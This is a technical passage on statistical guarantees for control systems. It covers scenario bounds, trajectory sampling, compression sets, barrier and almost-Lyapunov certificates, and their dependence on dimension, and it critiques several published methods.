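Some controllers draw new disturbance samples at every step, so their one-step bounds apply at whatever state the system has reached. For example, the drone controller of do Nascimento and colleagues must sample at least ρ/ε − 1 disturbance sequences, or scenarios, at each step to bound the expected share of unsafe time steps by ε, where ρ is an upper bound on the number of support constraints.

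The formula follows from a symmetry argument. Suppose we draw m+1 scenarios, set one aside at random and use the other m to choose the control action. The action can violate the safety condition for the omitted scenario only if that scenario is one of the at most ρ support constraints of the full problem, so the probability of a violation is at most ρ/(m+1). For the four drones, ρ is 6, so a 5% bound requires 119 scenarios per step and a 1% bound requires 599.

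If 1% of steps across all runs are unsafe, a run of 1,000 steps contains ten unsafe steps on average. Every run might contain ten, or one run in a hundred might be unsafe throughout. The probability that a run contains at least one unsafe step can therefore be anywhere from 1% to 100%.

The symmetry argument also bounds that probability. If the scenarios are new at each step and the controller can always find a solution, the chance of a violation on the next step is at most ε at every state. The product bound then applies, but with ε = 0.01 it guarantees only that a run of 1,000 steps has no violation with probability at least 0.00004.

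Do Nascimento and colleagues also bound the violation probability for the particular scenarios drawn at a given step, with confidence 1−β. The bound can fail at each step with probability up to β, and this risk accumulates over a long run. In one of their examples β is 10⁻⁴, so over 1,000 steps the chance that the bound fails at least once could be nearly 10%.

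## Drawing whole trajectories as the samples

An engineer who can run the system from its initial states can use each complete run as one sample, which removes the need for density ratios or one-step bounds. The engineer draws an initial state from the real initial distribution, runs the system for T steps, and counts the run as a violation if the decrease condition fails at any of the states x(0), …, x(T−1). The probability that a run is a violation is then exactly the visit probability. If a scenario bound limits this probability to ε, the failure probability is also at most ε, provided the initial-set and unsafe-set conditions hold everywhere.

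Sampling whole trajectories quickly reveals the failures that state sampling missed in the earlier examples. For the map that sends nearly every state to 1/2, the second state of the first sampled run almost certainly lies in V. In the leaking disc with α = 1, almost every run of 30 time units leaves through the patch.

For a certificate chosen in advance, 2,062 runs without a violation bound the visit probability by 1% with β = 10⁻⁹, whatever the horizon. Sampling one state at a random time from each run would take about 207,000 runs to get the same bound for T = 100, because ε would have to be a hundred times smaller. Those runs would be half as long on average, so sampling whole trajectories takes about one-fiftieth as many simulation steps.

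The scenario theorem also covers certificates that an optimiser fits to the runs. If the certificate is linear in its coefficients, each run contributes T linear inequalities, which together define one convex set of permitted coefficients. The theorem treats this set as a single constraint, and for a given ε and confidence level, the number of samples required depends only on the number of decision variables. The cubic certificate with ten coefficients therefore still needs about 61,450 samples for ε = 0.001, but each sample is now a run. A longer horizon takes more simulation and makes a valid certificate harder to find, but it doesn't weaken the bound.

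### Learning a certificate from runs

*Learning Stability Certificates from Data* applies this idea to certificates that needn't be linear in their parameters, including neural networks with smooth activation functions. For a Lyapunov function W, it defines the error as

err(W) = Prob{ max over t of [ ∇W(x(t))·f(x(t)) + a(W(x(t))) ] > 0 },

where the initial state is random and a is an increasing function with a(0) = 0, such as a(W) = λW. Because the definition uses the worst value along the trajectory, a single bad moment makes the whole run a violation.

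The term a(W) requires W to fall at a minimum rate, which matters for convergence. In the earlier example of a false equilibrium, trajectories that start well above 1/2 approach 1/2 + η without ever reaching it. W falls at every moment along them, so a test that only checks whether W is falling would find no violation. Requiring a rate with λ = 0.02 does reveal violations, because every trajectory that starts above 0.6 comes within 0.1 of 1/2 by time 12, and from then on W falls too slowly.

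The training problem is to find a W that satisfies the condition with a margin γ > 0 along all n sampled trajectories. If such a W exists, then with confidence 1−β its error is at most a constant times

k (ln n)³ / (γ² n),

plus a smaller term that depends on β. Here k is the number of parameters, so apart from the logarithms the error shrinks like k/n. The proof starts from the fact that a solution makes no errors on the training data. It then uses the margin and a measure of how flexible the family of functions is to bound the error on new trajectories.

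When W is a polynomial built from a d × d matrix, as in sum-of-squares methods, k would be d(d+1)/2. A more careful estimate makes the bound grow with d instead of d², again ignoring logarithmic factors.

The theorem assumes that all trajectories stay in a bounded region and that the parameters are bounded. The margin also limits how long the runs can be, because both terms of the condition approach zero near the target. A run can therefore satisfy the condition with a fixed margin only until it gets close to the target.

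The constant in the bound includes a factor that the theorem doesn't specify, so nobody can calculate a numerical guarantee from it. The experiments instead count violations on fresh trajectories and turn the count into an upper bound with 99% confidence.

One experiment uses a simulated four-legged robot, which receives a random push and returns to a standing position under a hand-tuned controller. A test run violates the certificate if the learned function fails to decrease as required at any of 199 steps. With 50,000 training trajectories and another 10,000 for testing, the median upper bound on the probability of a violation was 1.11% over 30 trials. This bound does not cover how often the robot falls over.

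Engineers may not have a separate test set, so the experiment also held back a tenth of the 50,000 trajectories for testing. The median bound was then 1.99%.

The second system has six state variables and follows the downhill direction of a nonconvex function. Its certificate is a contraction metric, a state-dependent measure of distance under which nearby trajectories approach each other. Each sample is a pair of trajectories with slightly different starting points. With 4,000 training samples, the median upper bound on the probability of violation was 5.85%.

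In these experiments, the probability is over the random push or the random starting points. With a further stability assumption, the paper also limits where in the state space the decrease condition can fail. That result belongs with the smoothness arguments in the next section.

### Transitions from the same run

A run of 100 steps contains 100 transitions, but counting them as 100 samples gives a bound that is far too small. *A Barrier-Based Scenario Approach to Verify Safety-Critical Systems* counts them this way. Its method takes a given function h that is nonnegative at safe states and finds the largest number γ such that

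h(x(k+1)) ≥ γ · |h(x(k))|

for every recorded transition. If γ is at least zero, h was nonnegative after every recorded step. If γ is negative, the data contain a step to a state where h is negative, and the method reports a counterexample. Each run also has random parameters, such as the robots' destinations, which stay fixed during the run.

Since γ is the only decision variable, the binomial tail reduces to (1−ε)^N. The paper's main theorem is that if γ ≥ 0, then with confidence 1 − (1−ε)^N, where N is the number of transitions, a new random run stays safe over the horizon with probability at least 1−ε.

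The proof relies on a lemma that equates the probability of drawing a violating transition with the probability of drawing an initial condition whose run contains one, but these are different quantities. If each run has 100 transitions and one run in ten contains a single violating transition, then 10% of the runs violate the condition but only 0.1% of the transitions do. For runs of T transitions, the share of violating runs can be up to T times the share of violating transitions.

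The transitions within a run are also not independent. The paper tests a simulator of the Robotarium, a test bed for groups of small robots, with three robots and 100 runs of 100 steps each. Counting every transition as a sample gives N = 10,000 and ε = 0.0014 with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶. If each run instead counts as one constraint on γ, the scenario theorem applies with N = 100 and gives ε of about 0.13 at the same confidence. Reaching 0.0014 would then require about 9,900 runs.

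The same correction applies to a test of a physical four-legged robot that had to avoid four obstacles. The paper reports ε = 0.0019 from 50 runs of 150 steps, but 50 independent runs support only a bound of about 0.24.

The simulator may still be as safe as the paper concludes. Another 50,000 runs gave an estimated failure probability close to zero, which is much stronger evidence than the original 100 runs. On the physical Robotarium, the robots came too close together in one of 100 runs, so the method correctly reported a counterexample.

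### Compression sets

The scenario theorem for convex programs needs a limit on the number of support constraints, but no useful limit is known before a neural network is trained. Rickard and colleagues instead measure, after training, how many trajectories the certificate depends on. They define a compression set as a subset of the training trajectories from which the training algorithm would produce the same certificate. If a small subset determines the certificate, the remaining trajectories test it, much as in the convex case.

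Suppose N independent trajectories produce a certificate with a compression set of k trajectories. Their Theorem 1 states that with confidence at least 1−β, a new trajectory violates the certificate's conditions with probability at most ε(k, β, N). For k < N, this is the solution between k/N and 1 of

(β/2N) Σ (m = k to N−1) [C(m, k)/C(N, k)] (1−ε)^(m−N) + (β/6N) Σ (m = N+1 to 4N) [C(m, k)/C(N, k)] (1−ε)^(m−N) = 1.

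With N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁵, solving the equation gives ε of about 0.020 for k = 2, 0.036 for k = 10 and 0.095 for k = 50. The equation does not include the number of state variables or network weights, although a harder problem may lead to a larger k.

The proof considers what would happen if a new trajectory joined the training data:

1. If the new trajectory violates the certificate's conditions, adding it changes the certificate that the algorithm produces.
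2. If the certificate changes, the compression set must change too, because the compression set determines the certificate.
3. By an earlier theorem of Campi and Garatti, one more random trajectory changes the compression set with probability at most ε(k, β, N).

The violating trajectories are therefore among those that change the compression set, and their probability is at most ε.

The theorem formally assumes that no single trajectory has positive probability and that the algorithm has two consistency properties. First, if a subset isn't a compression set for some data, it doesn't become one when another trajectory is added. Second, if a subset is a compression set whichever one of several new trajectories is added, it is also one when all of them are added.

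These assumptions don't guarantee the first step of the proof, so that step is an additional requirement on the algorithm. For example, an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same function has both consistency properties, and the empty set is a compression set for it. With N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁵, the theorem would give ε of about 0.015, even if the function violated the conditions on every trajectory.

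Rickard and colleagues' algorithm responds to violations because it reduces the loss of the worst trajectory, where the loss measures how badly a trajectory breaks the conditions. It keeps a running compression set and normally adjusts the network using the worst trajectory in that set. If another trajectory has at least as large a loss and would adjust the network in a conflicting direction, the algorithm uses that trajectory instead and adds it to the set. Running the algorithm again on the final set reproduces the same adjustments.

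If some loss remains, a second procedure discards the compression set, trains on the remaining trajectories and repeats until the loss is zero. This lets the method handle systems in which some trajectories are unsafe, but the discarded trajectories still count toward k, so each round raises ε.

Once the loss is zero on all the remaining trajectories, a new violating trajectory would have the worst loss, and further training would adjust the network in response. But training stops when the worst loss found so far changes by less than a set tolerance, which could in principle happen before the network adjusts. A proof for the algorithm would need to rule that out.

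Corollary 1 applies the result to safety. A trajectory that satisfies the certificate's conditions stays safe for T steps, so every unsafe trajectory violates them. With confidence at least 1−β, the failure probability is therefore at most ε(k, β, N). The same reasoning covers certificates for reaching a goal within T steps, with or without an unsafe set to avoid. In a noisy system, the probability is over the disturbances as well as the initial state.

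### Between the recorded times

A computer records a continuous trajectory only at certain times, and the certificate's condition may fail between them. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) extends the method to cover these gaps. It replaces the discrete-time limit on how much B may rise per step with a limit on B's rate of change, and T becomes a length of time.

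Applying the discrete-time theorem to the recorded states gives a bound that covers only the recorded moments. To cover the whole trajectory, Rickard and colleagues calculate the average rate of change of B between consecutive records and require it to stay below the limit by a margin

d = t̄ · M_f · (M_B L_f + M_f L_B).

Here t̄ is the longest gap between records, M_f and M_B bound the size of f and of the gradient of B, and L_f and L_B bound how quickly each can change with the state.

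The margin works because B's rate of change equals its average over the gap at some moment in that gap. The rate can vary no faster than M_f(M_B L_f + M_f L_B), so it can't exceed the average by more than d anywhere in the gap. Every continuous trajectory that violates the original condition therefore also violates the stricter condition on the records, so the same ε applies.

For example, suppose M_f = 2, the other three constants are 1, the horizon is 10, and the infimum of B on the unsafe set exceeds its supremum on the initial set by 1. B may then rise at a rate of up to 0.1. With 100 records per unit of time, the margin is 0.06, which leaves an allowed rate of 0.04 between records. With 50 records, the margin is 0.12, which exceeds 0.1, so B has to fall between every pair of consecutive records. This method requires knowledge of the system to supply the constants for f, and the discrete-time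 method doesn't.

### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

A policy trained by reinforcement learning may choose its actions at random, and its environment may respond at random. *PAS* (Singh and Easwaran, 2024) draws whole trajectories from a simulator, so its probability is over the initial state, the policy's actions and the environment's responses.

The bound limits the probability that a trajectory's total cost, with later costs discounted, exceeds a threshold. Staying within the threshold is a weaker requirement than staying out of the unsafe region. In the navigation task, each step in the unsafe region costs 10 and the threshold is 20, so a trajectory can spend two steps there and still count as safe.

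With 10,000 trajectories and 99.999% confidence, the guaranteed probability of staying within the threshold was 0.997 for navigation, 0.824 for a car climbing a hill and 0.984 for balancing a pole on a cart. For policies with less training, the values were 0.333, 0.303 and 0.141. The formula for this guarantee gives at most about 0.9977 with 10,000 trajectories, even if none violate the threshold, and a value of 0.824 corresponds to about 1,560 trajectories over the threshold.

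Singh and Easwaran also fit a barrier function to the trajectories and say that trajectories don't leave the region where it is nonnegative. But they identify the violating trajectories by total cost before fitting this function, so it doesn't affect the reported probability. For the better navigation policy, 2,431 of the sampled states in the fitted region were also in the unsafe region.

Prashant and Easwaran build on this method with barrier functions that take a learned summary of the state as input. A variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few random variables, produces the summary from images of the environment. Their safety rule labels whole trajectories, so it can cover requirements such as a limit on average speed, which no single state can violate. The probability is over trajectories of the trained policy and also over the encoding, because the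 summary is random.

Lower and upper bounds on the probability of a violation were calculated from 1,000 trajectories, with an error probability of 0.001. After initial training, a second phase started training runs from initial states likely to lead to uncertain regions. For a simulated four-legged "ant", the bounds were 0.11 and 0.41 after initial training and 0.09 and 0.18 after the second phase. For the pole on a cart, they went from 0.21 and 0.48 to 0.10 and 0.15. The bounds from the two phases are comparable only if the test trajectories start from the same distribution.

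Their simplified formula also slightly underestimates ε. With one parameter and no observed violations, it gives ε = 0, whereas the theorem it is based on gives about 0.007 for 1,000 trajectories.

### Trajectories of prediction errors

Trajectories of prediction errors can also serve as samples. In model predictive control, the controller repeatedly plans H steps ahead, applies the first input of the plan and then plans again from the new state. Calafiore (2026), in *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates*, studies linear systems with random disturbances. The actual state differs from the planned one by an error that follows

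e(t+1) = A e(t) + w(t),

where A is a fixed matrix and w(t) is the disturbance. A "tube" is a set of error trajectories, and the controller leaves enough room in its plan for any error in the tube.

An engineer can build a tube by collecting N error trajectories and scoring each one, such as by its largest error relative to the room available at that step. The engineer then discards the r trajectories with the highest scores and uses the highest remaining score as the limit. The binomial tail from the first section, with r + 1 in place of d, gives the chance that a new error trajectory's probability of leaving the tube exceeds ε. For example, discarding nine of 41,700 error trajectories gives ε = 0.001 with β = 10⁻⁹.

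As long as the error trajectory stays in the tube, the planned H steps satisfy every limit on the states and inputs. The usual alternative sets a separate margin for each limit at each step and adds up the risks. With four limits and 20 steps, it must divide ε among 80 events. It therefore counts a disturbance several times if that disturbance exceeds several limits at several steps, whereas the tube method counts it as one trajectory.

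The probability in this guarantee is over the disturbances during the next H steps, starting from the measured current state. Because the error equation doesn't involve the planned state, the same bound applies at every state from which the controller can find a plan, provided the disturbances don't depend on the state. The guarantee therefore doesn't average over initial states. In a nonlinear system, the errors may depend on the state, and Calafiore leaves a full theory for that case open.

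Over T rounds of planning, the probability of breaking a limit or failing to find a plan is at most Tε. The rounds needn't be independent, but the bound ε must hold in each round given everything that has happened so far. Disturbances that persist over time can violate this condition, since a strong gust now makes another more likely.

For safety over an unlimited horizon, Calafiore adds a backup controller that keeps the state inside an invariant set under any disturbance within a known range. That part of the guarantee comes from the assumed range, not from the sampled trajectories.

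### Conditions on the guarantee

A bound computed from runs of T steps doesn't cover step T + 1. Suppose the leaking disc has α = 1 and the initial states are uniformly distributed within 0.5 of the centre. No trajectory reaches the patch before time 6.6, so an engineer who stops every run at time 6 finds no violations, however many runs they do. Their bound is correct for that horizon, but by time 30 more than 99.9% of the trajectories have left the disc.

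The bound also depends on the initial distribution. If a new initial distribution makes no set more than C₀ times as probable as before, the failure probability is at most C₀ε. Unlike the bound from state samples, this one doesn't need density ratios for later steps. If the controller changes, we still need either new runs or a bound on how often the old and new controllers act differently.

ε gives no guarantee for a particular initial state. In a deterministic system, every run from the same state has the same outcome. If a robot always starts from the same dock, and that dock is among the 0.1% of initial states that lead to failure, it fails every time. In a noisy system, ε bounds the failure probability averaged over the initial states, so the probability at a few of them may still be as high as 1.

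Sampling trajectories also doesn't verify the initial-set and unsafe-set conditions. Rickard and colleagues include both conditions in the event that Theorem 1 bounds, but they train the network to satisfy them at a finite set of points, for example on a grid. If B has the wrong sign between those points, the proof of safety may fail even for trajectories that satisfy the condition on successive states. In their example with eight state variables, the unsafe set is a cube with sides of 0.4. A grid with a spacing of 0.1 has 390,625 points in that cube, and halving the spacing raises that to about 43 million.

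As with state samples, an engineer can instead verify these conditions with interval arithmetic or build them into the certificate's formula. The Lyapunov functions in *Learning Stability Certificates from Data* have the form xᵀ(L(x)L(x)ᵀ + I)x, where I is the identity matrix and L(x) is a matrix that the network computes. This is positive at every state except the target, whatever the network's weights. For a barrier certificate, the engineer can also test fresh runs and count any run that enters the unsafe set as a violation. The bound on unsafe trajectories then holds even if B has the wrong sign between grid points.

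## When smoothness turns a small violation set into a safety guarantee

A known limit on how steep f can be can rule out systems like the earlier map with slope 5/ε, which sends nearly every state to 1/2 and then to an unsafe state. State samples are then enough, without density ratios or sampled trajectories. The guarantee covers every trajectory in a region, whatever the distribution of the initial state, but it usually requires an ε that becomes impractically small as the number of state variables grows.

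### The largest ball in a small set

Suppose P is uniform on a region X of n-dimensional space, and P(V) ≤ ε. A ball of radius r has volume v_n · rⁿ, where v_n is the volume of the unit ball (π in two dimensions). If V contains such a ball, the ball's volume can't exceed ε · vol(X), so r is at most

r(ε) = (ε · vol(X) / v_n)^(1/n).

*Learning Stability Certificates from Data* proves this lemma as a step toward a stability theorem described below. A ball of radius slightly larger than r(ε) can't fit inside V, so every state farther than r(ε) from the edge of X has a state outside V within about r(ε) of it.

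Let q(x) = B(f(x)) − B(x), the amount by which B rises in one step from x. Suppose q is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning its values at two states differ by at most L times the distance between them. Since q is at most 0 outside V, it is at most L · r(ε) at every state away from the edge.

For example, on an interval of length 1, r(ε) = ε/2. With ε = 0.001 and L = 10, B rises by at most 0.005 per step. If B starts at or below 0 and is at least 0.5 in the unsafe set, a trajectory needs at least 100 steps to become unsafe, as long as it stays in the sampled region and away from the interval's ends. For the steep map, L = 5/ε and the limit is 2.5 per step, which rules out nothing because B never exceeds 1.

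The radius grows quickly with the number of state variables. The table shows this for a cube with sides of length 1.

| State variables | r(ε) for ε = 10⁻⁴ | Share of the cube farther than r(ε) from the edge | ε needed for r(ε) = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.006 | 98% | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 0.16 | 9% | 5.2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.00025% | 2.6 × 10⁻²⁰ |

In ten dimensions, a set that fills only one ten-thousandth of the cube can contain a ball more than two-thirds as wide as the cube.

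Doubling the radius extends the result to the edge of the cube. Only 1/2ⁿ of a ball centred at a corner lies inside the cube, but doubling the ball's radius compensates by multiplying its volume by 2ⁿ. This works as long as the doubled radius is at most half the cube's width, which it isn't in the ten-dimensional case.

### Sampling with a margin

The lemma limits how much B can rise. To show that B doesn't rise at all, the engineer can require the stricter condition q(xᵢ) ≤ −L · r(ε) at the samples. Let V now be the set where this condition fails, and suppose the scenario theorem gives P(V) ≤ ε. Every state away from the edge has a neighbour outside V within about r(ε), and q can increase by at most L · r(ε) over that distance. So q is at most 0 at every such state, and the original decrease condition holds there.

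If the set where B ≤ 0 lies in this inner part of X, that set is invariant. Given the other two barrier conditions, every trajectory from the initial set then stays safe forever. ε no longer appears in this conclusion, but the conclusion still holds with confidence 1−β, because an unlucky sample can miss a large V. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) makes the same observation about independent samples in general.

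A margin also makes the earlier false equilibrium near 1/2 easy to find by sampling states. With the same minimum rate of decrease as before, dW/dt ≤ −0.02W, every state within 0.1 of 1/2 violates the condition, so P(V) is at least 0.2 however small η is.

No choice of B gives a margin at a state where the system rests, because f(x) = x there and so q(x) = 0. The stricter condition therefore fails. One remedy is to require B(f(x)) ≤ κB(x) with κ below 1, as Aminzadeh and colleagues do. This condition allows a margin at a resting state if B is sufficiently negative there. Another remedy is to let B rise by a small constant c at each step over a finite horizon.

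Aminzadeh and colleagues also prove a version without randomness. Suppose every state in X lies within distance s of some sample. If all the barrier conditions hold at the samples with a margin of at least L · s, they hold everywhere. For the price model, they found B(x) = 0.2x² + 0.1054x − 1.6155, with κ = 0.83 and a margin of 0.0053.

They take L to be 0.1188, the steepest slope of the decrease condition. But B has a slope of up to about 1.19, and their theorem requires the larger value. The certificate still passes, because with s at 8 × 10⁻⁵ the required margin is only about 0.0001, and the actual margin is 0.0053. With that margin, each sample covers all prices within about 0.0045 of it, so about 250 evenly spaced prices would be enough to check this certificate.

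Nejati, Lavaei and colleagues (2023) apply the same reasoning to random samples when f is unknown, in a theorem that Rickard and colleagues restate. Their program minimises the slack η over sampled pairs of successive states, allowing B to rise by c per step over T steps. Let ε be the scenario bound for this program, and let δ be a radius at which every ball centred in X has probability at least ε under P. If the minimum slack is at most −L · δ, where L is a Lipschitz constant for all the conditions, then with confidence 1−β every trajectory from the initial set stays safe for T steps. Rickard and colleagues omit the minus sign, but without it the theorem would allow violations at the samples. To apply the theorem, an engineer needs to know L and enough about P to find δ. For a fixed δ, the required ε shrinks exponentially with the number of state variables.

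Salamati and colleagues take a similar approach to noisy systems and bound the probability of staying safe. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2026) say that both methods scale exponentially with the dimension.

The number of samples needed grows quickly with dimension. Suppose L = 1 and a certificate chosen in advance has a margin of 0.01 on the unit cube. With β = 10⁻⁹, establishing the required ε takes about 66,000 random samples in two dimensions, 4 trillion in six and 8 × 10²⁰ in ten. A cubic grid with a point within 0.01 of every state removes the chance β of an unrepresentative sample. It needs fewer points than random sampling in two dimensions (about 5,000) but more in ten (about 10²²).

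Aminzadeh and colleagues point to methods that estimate the Lipschitz constant from the collected data, but such an estimate can miss the behaviour that the constant is supposed to exclude. In the steep map with a small ε, the samples will probably all miss the steep interval, in which case every recorded successor is 1/2 and the estimated slope of f is zero. A bound on the constant derived from physics, or from the weights of a neural network, doesn't have this weakness.

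### Almost Lyapunov functions

The margin argument proves that no violations exist. Liu and colleagues prove convergence even when a Lyapunov function W rises in some places. They argue that a smooth system can't stay in a small violation set long enough for the rise to matter.

Their region D consists of the states where c₁ ≤ W(x) ≤ c₂, a band around the origin that excludes the origin itself. Outside the violation set V, W falls quickly, with dW/dt < −aW for some rate a > 0. Inside V, it may fall more slowly or rise. The theorem assumes that

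- f and the gradient of W are Lipschitz, and D is closed and bounded,
- the velocity f(x) is never zero in D,
- the largest value of dW/dt in D, called b, is less than ac₁,
- every connected component of V has volume at most ε, where ε is below a threshold ε̄ that depends on the other constants.

For two constants g and h, if a trajectory starts in D with W below c₂ − hε^(1/n) − gε, then W never reaches c₂ and, after some finite time, stays at or below c₁ + hε^(1/n) + gε. This deterministic guarantee means that every trajectory that starts in a region slightly smaller than D stays inside D's outer edge and ends up in a neighbourhood of the origin slightly larger than the one D leaves out.

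The proof is easier to follow with the paper's numerical example, in which the state spirals toward the origin, W is the squared distance from the origin, and V is a disc of radius 0.01 centred at (0.8, 0). Liu and colleagues take D to be the ring between radii 0.7 and 1, so c₁ = 0.49 and c₂ = 1, and they set a = 2.

**The tube.** Because f and the gradient of W are Lipschitz, dW/dt is too, with a constant α of about 186 in the example. Choose a number θ between 0 and 1, here 0.6, and consider a state where dW/dt ≥ −θaW. W may be rising there, or falling too slowly. Nearby states can't be very different, so all states in D within a distance

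ρ = (1 − θ)ac₁ / (α + θaM)

also belong to V, where M is the largest size of the gradient of W. In the example, M = 2 and ρ is about 0.0021. As the state moves, the disc of radius ρ perpendicular to its velocity sweeps out a tube, and the whole tube lies in one component of V. The buffer hε^(1/n) keeps the tube from crossing the edge of D.

**The time limit.** The volume of the tube is its cross-section times its length, and it can't exceed ε. Since the speed is at least some v > 0, the time the state spends in this part of V is at most

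ε / (v · volume of the cross-section).

In the plane, the cross-section is a line segment of length 2ρ. If v = 1.4 and ε is the area of the disc, 3.14 × 10⁻⁴, the limit is about 0.054 units of time.

This calculation would count some volume twice if the tube overlapped itself. The path can't bend too sharply, because its radius of curvature is at least v divided by the Lipschitz constant of f, or 0.0154 in the example. A tube thinner than this can't overlap itself unless it is long enough to curl most of the way round a circle. One of the two conditions that define ε̄ ensures that V is too small to contain a tube that long.

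When a trajectory enters or leaves the part of V where dW/dt ≥ −θaW, W is falling at a rate of at least θac₁, or 0.588. In between, dW/dt never exceeds b = 0.0128. At that rate throughout a visit lasting 0.054, W would rise by about 0.00069. But dW/dt can change by at most about 416 per unit of time, so it takes time to climb from −0.588 and come back down, which reduces the total by about 0.00087. W is therefore at least about 0.00018 lower at the end of such a visit than at the start. The second condition on ε̄ guarantees a net decrease in general.

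W decays exponentially however many components the trajectory crosses, because it falls at a relative rate of at least θa between visits and each complete visit lowers it further. Only a visit already under way at the start or still under way at the end can raise W. Each such visit raises it by at most gε/2, or by at most gε if a single visit lasts the whole time.

The two conditions give thresholds of 3.86 × 10⁻⁴ and 3.95 × 10⁻⁴. The paper defines ε̄ as the smaller one, although its example prints the larger. The disc's area is below both, so every trajectory that starts with W ≤ 0.9951 reaches a disc of radius about 0.704 around the origin. For this result, Liu and colleagues use a buffer of 0.0042, which is enough for a tube of radius 0.0021. The general formula would give a buffer of 0.02.

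### What the tube argument adds

The ball lemma alone would also prove convergence if V were smaller. If W isn't falling at some state, setting θ = 0 in the formula for ρ shows that V contains a ball of radius ac₁/α, or about 0.0053. If every component of V had an area below 8.7 × 10⁻⁵, no such ball would fit, and W would fall everywhere except possibly near the edge of D. The tube argument allows components with more than four times that area. With the same smoothness constants, it works for a disc of radius up to about 0.011, which is only slightly larger than the disc in the example.

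The allowed volume is still conservative. The actual crossing takes just over 0.01 time units, about a quarter of the limit in the proof. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the tube's radius, which is only about a fifth of the disc's.

An earlier theorem, which they describe in an appendix, doesn't assume a nonzero velocity. It compares each trajectory with a nearby one that avoids V. Its threshold is so small that they couldn't construct an example where W rises anywhere.

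The proof of convergence to the origin uses the tube theorem repeatedly, on bands of the form c ≤ W ≤ 2c. Each application reduces W by at least a sixth. The components of V must be smaller closer to the origin, because the permitted volume shrinks with c and with the lowest speed in the band.

### Why the theorem needs its hypotheses

If the velocity is zero somewhere in D, the time limit is infinite, and V may hide a false equilibrium of the kind described earlier. A state that moves very slowly can also stay in a small component for a long time. The lower limit on speed, together with the Lipschitz constant, also prevents the state from circling inside a tiny region without sweeping out new volume.

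The condition b < ac₁ keeps short visits from raising W. Suppose dW/dt rises linearly from −θac₁ to b and then falls linearly back. Its average over the visit is (b − θac₁)/2, which is negative only if b < θac₁. If b is larger, W may increase slightly on each visit, and a trajectory that passes through many components could drift outward. When b < ac₁, some θ below 1 satisfies b < θac₁.

Large components can contain closed orbits. Suppose the example had a circular orbit of radius 0.8 around the origin. W would be constant on it, so with the same constants every state within 0.0053 of the orbit would belong to V. These states would form a ring with an area of about 0.053, more than a hundred times ε̄, so the theorem excludes such an orbit.

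The volume limit applies to each component separately, so the total volume of V may be much larger. Liu and colleagues point out that their example still works with many discs of radius 0.01 centred at a distance of 0.8 from the origin. A scenario bound limits the total, so it is stricter than necessary in this respect.

Smoothness matters most in the first step. A jump in velocity, like the one at the edge of the leaking patch, could make W rise without any surrounding ball of violations. Smoothing the jump over a thin rim makes the Lipschitz constant of f very large, which makes both the tube and the permitted volume very small.

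The engineer can check the volume condition by random sampling, but this takes many samples. In the example, ε̄ is about 0.024% of the area of D, and V occupies about 0.020%. Distinguishing between these two shares takes roughly four million samples at β = 10⁻⁹. The engineer would also need reliable values for the speed limits and the Lipschitz constants.

### Trajectories that stay close together

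*Learning Stability Certificates from Data* instead applies the ball lemma to initial states, so X is the set of initial states and V contains those whose trajectories violate dW/dt ≤ −λW at some moment. (The printed definition of V lacks the minus sign, but the proof uses it.) Theorem 5.1 shows that if V has probability at most ε under the uniform distribution, W decreases properly at nearly every state that trajectories visit.

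The key assumption is incremental stability, which means that two trajectories that start a distance s apart are at most ψ(s, t) apart at time t, where ψ goes to zero with s and never increases with t. This excludes the system with the false equilibrium, because two trajectories that start close together on either side of 1/2 − η end up about half a unit apart, one at the target and the other at 1/2 + η.

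Take an initial state at least r(ε) from the edge of X. By the ball lemma, another initial state at a distance of about r(ε) or less lies outside V. Its trajectory satisfies dW/dt ≤ −λW throughout, and the two trajectories stay within ψ(r(ε), t) of each other. Because W and dW/dt change smoothly with the state, the first trajectory satisfies

dW/dt ≤ −λW + K · ψ(r(ε), t),

where K depends on how steep W and dW/dt are.

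The last term matters only where W is small. Suppose W(x) ≥ μ|x|² for some μ > 0, and the engineer accepts a slightly slower rate of decrease, (1−θ)λ. The slower condition then holds at every state these trajectories visit, except possibly within a distance

√( K · ψ(r(ε), 0) / (θλμ) )

of the target.

For a certificate with k parameters and N sampled trajectories, ε in the paper's learning bound shrinks like k/N, up to logarithmic factors. In n dimensions, r(ε) then shrinks like (k/N)^(1/n). If ψ(s, 0) is at most proportional to s, the radius of the exceptional ball shrinks like the square root of r(ε), so reducing that radius to ζ takes a number of trajectories proportional to k · ζ^(−2n). Halving the radius multiplies the number of trajectories by 16 in two dimensions, 4,096 in six and about a million in ten. According to the paper, this exponential growth with dimension is unavoidable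 without further assumptions about the system.

Assuming incremental stability makes the proof simpler than that of Liu and colleagues, but it assumes much of what an engineer would want to prove. If the target belongs to X and ψ falls to zero over time, every trajectory must approach the one that stays at the target, so convergence follows without any certificate. The theorem adds a guarantee about W itself, which is useful when another controller relies on W. In one of the paper's experiments, a learned W helps a pendulum compensate for an unknown disturbance.

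The experiments also show why the theorem leaves out initial states near the edge. For a contraction metric learned on a damped Van der Pol oscillator, the violation set shrank as the number of trajectories grew, and the remaining violations moved to the boundary of the sampled region. For the pendulum, the median upper bound on the share of violating trajectories was about 0.46%, but the median share of violations on a grid of states was about 1.5%. The paper attributes the difference to grid points outside the region the trajectories reach.

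### Systems with more structure

A switched linear system follows x(k+1) = Aₛx(k), where s selects one of m matrices at each step, in an order the engineer doesn't control. *Data driven stability analysis of black-box switched linear systems* (Kenanian, Balkan and colleagues, 2019) estimates the long-run growth rate of such a system by learning one quadratic Lyapunov function for all the matrices. *Learning Stability Certificates from Data* notes that this analysis relies heavily on linearity. Linearity helps mainly because it makes the system homogeneous, which means that multiplying the state by a constant multiplies its successor by the same constant.

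Suppose the engineer samples a random direction x on the unit sphere and one of the m matrices Aₛ at random, then checks whether |Aₛx| ≤ γ|x|. If this inequality holds at x, it holds at every multiple of x, so samples from the sphere cover the whole space, and the guarantee need not exclude an outer edge or a ball around the origin. If a random pair violates the inequality with probability at most ε, then for each matrix the share of violating directions is at most mε.

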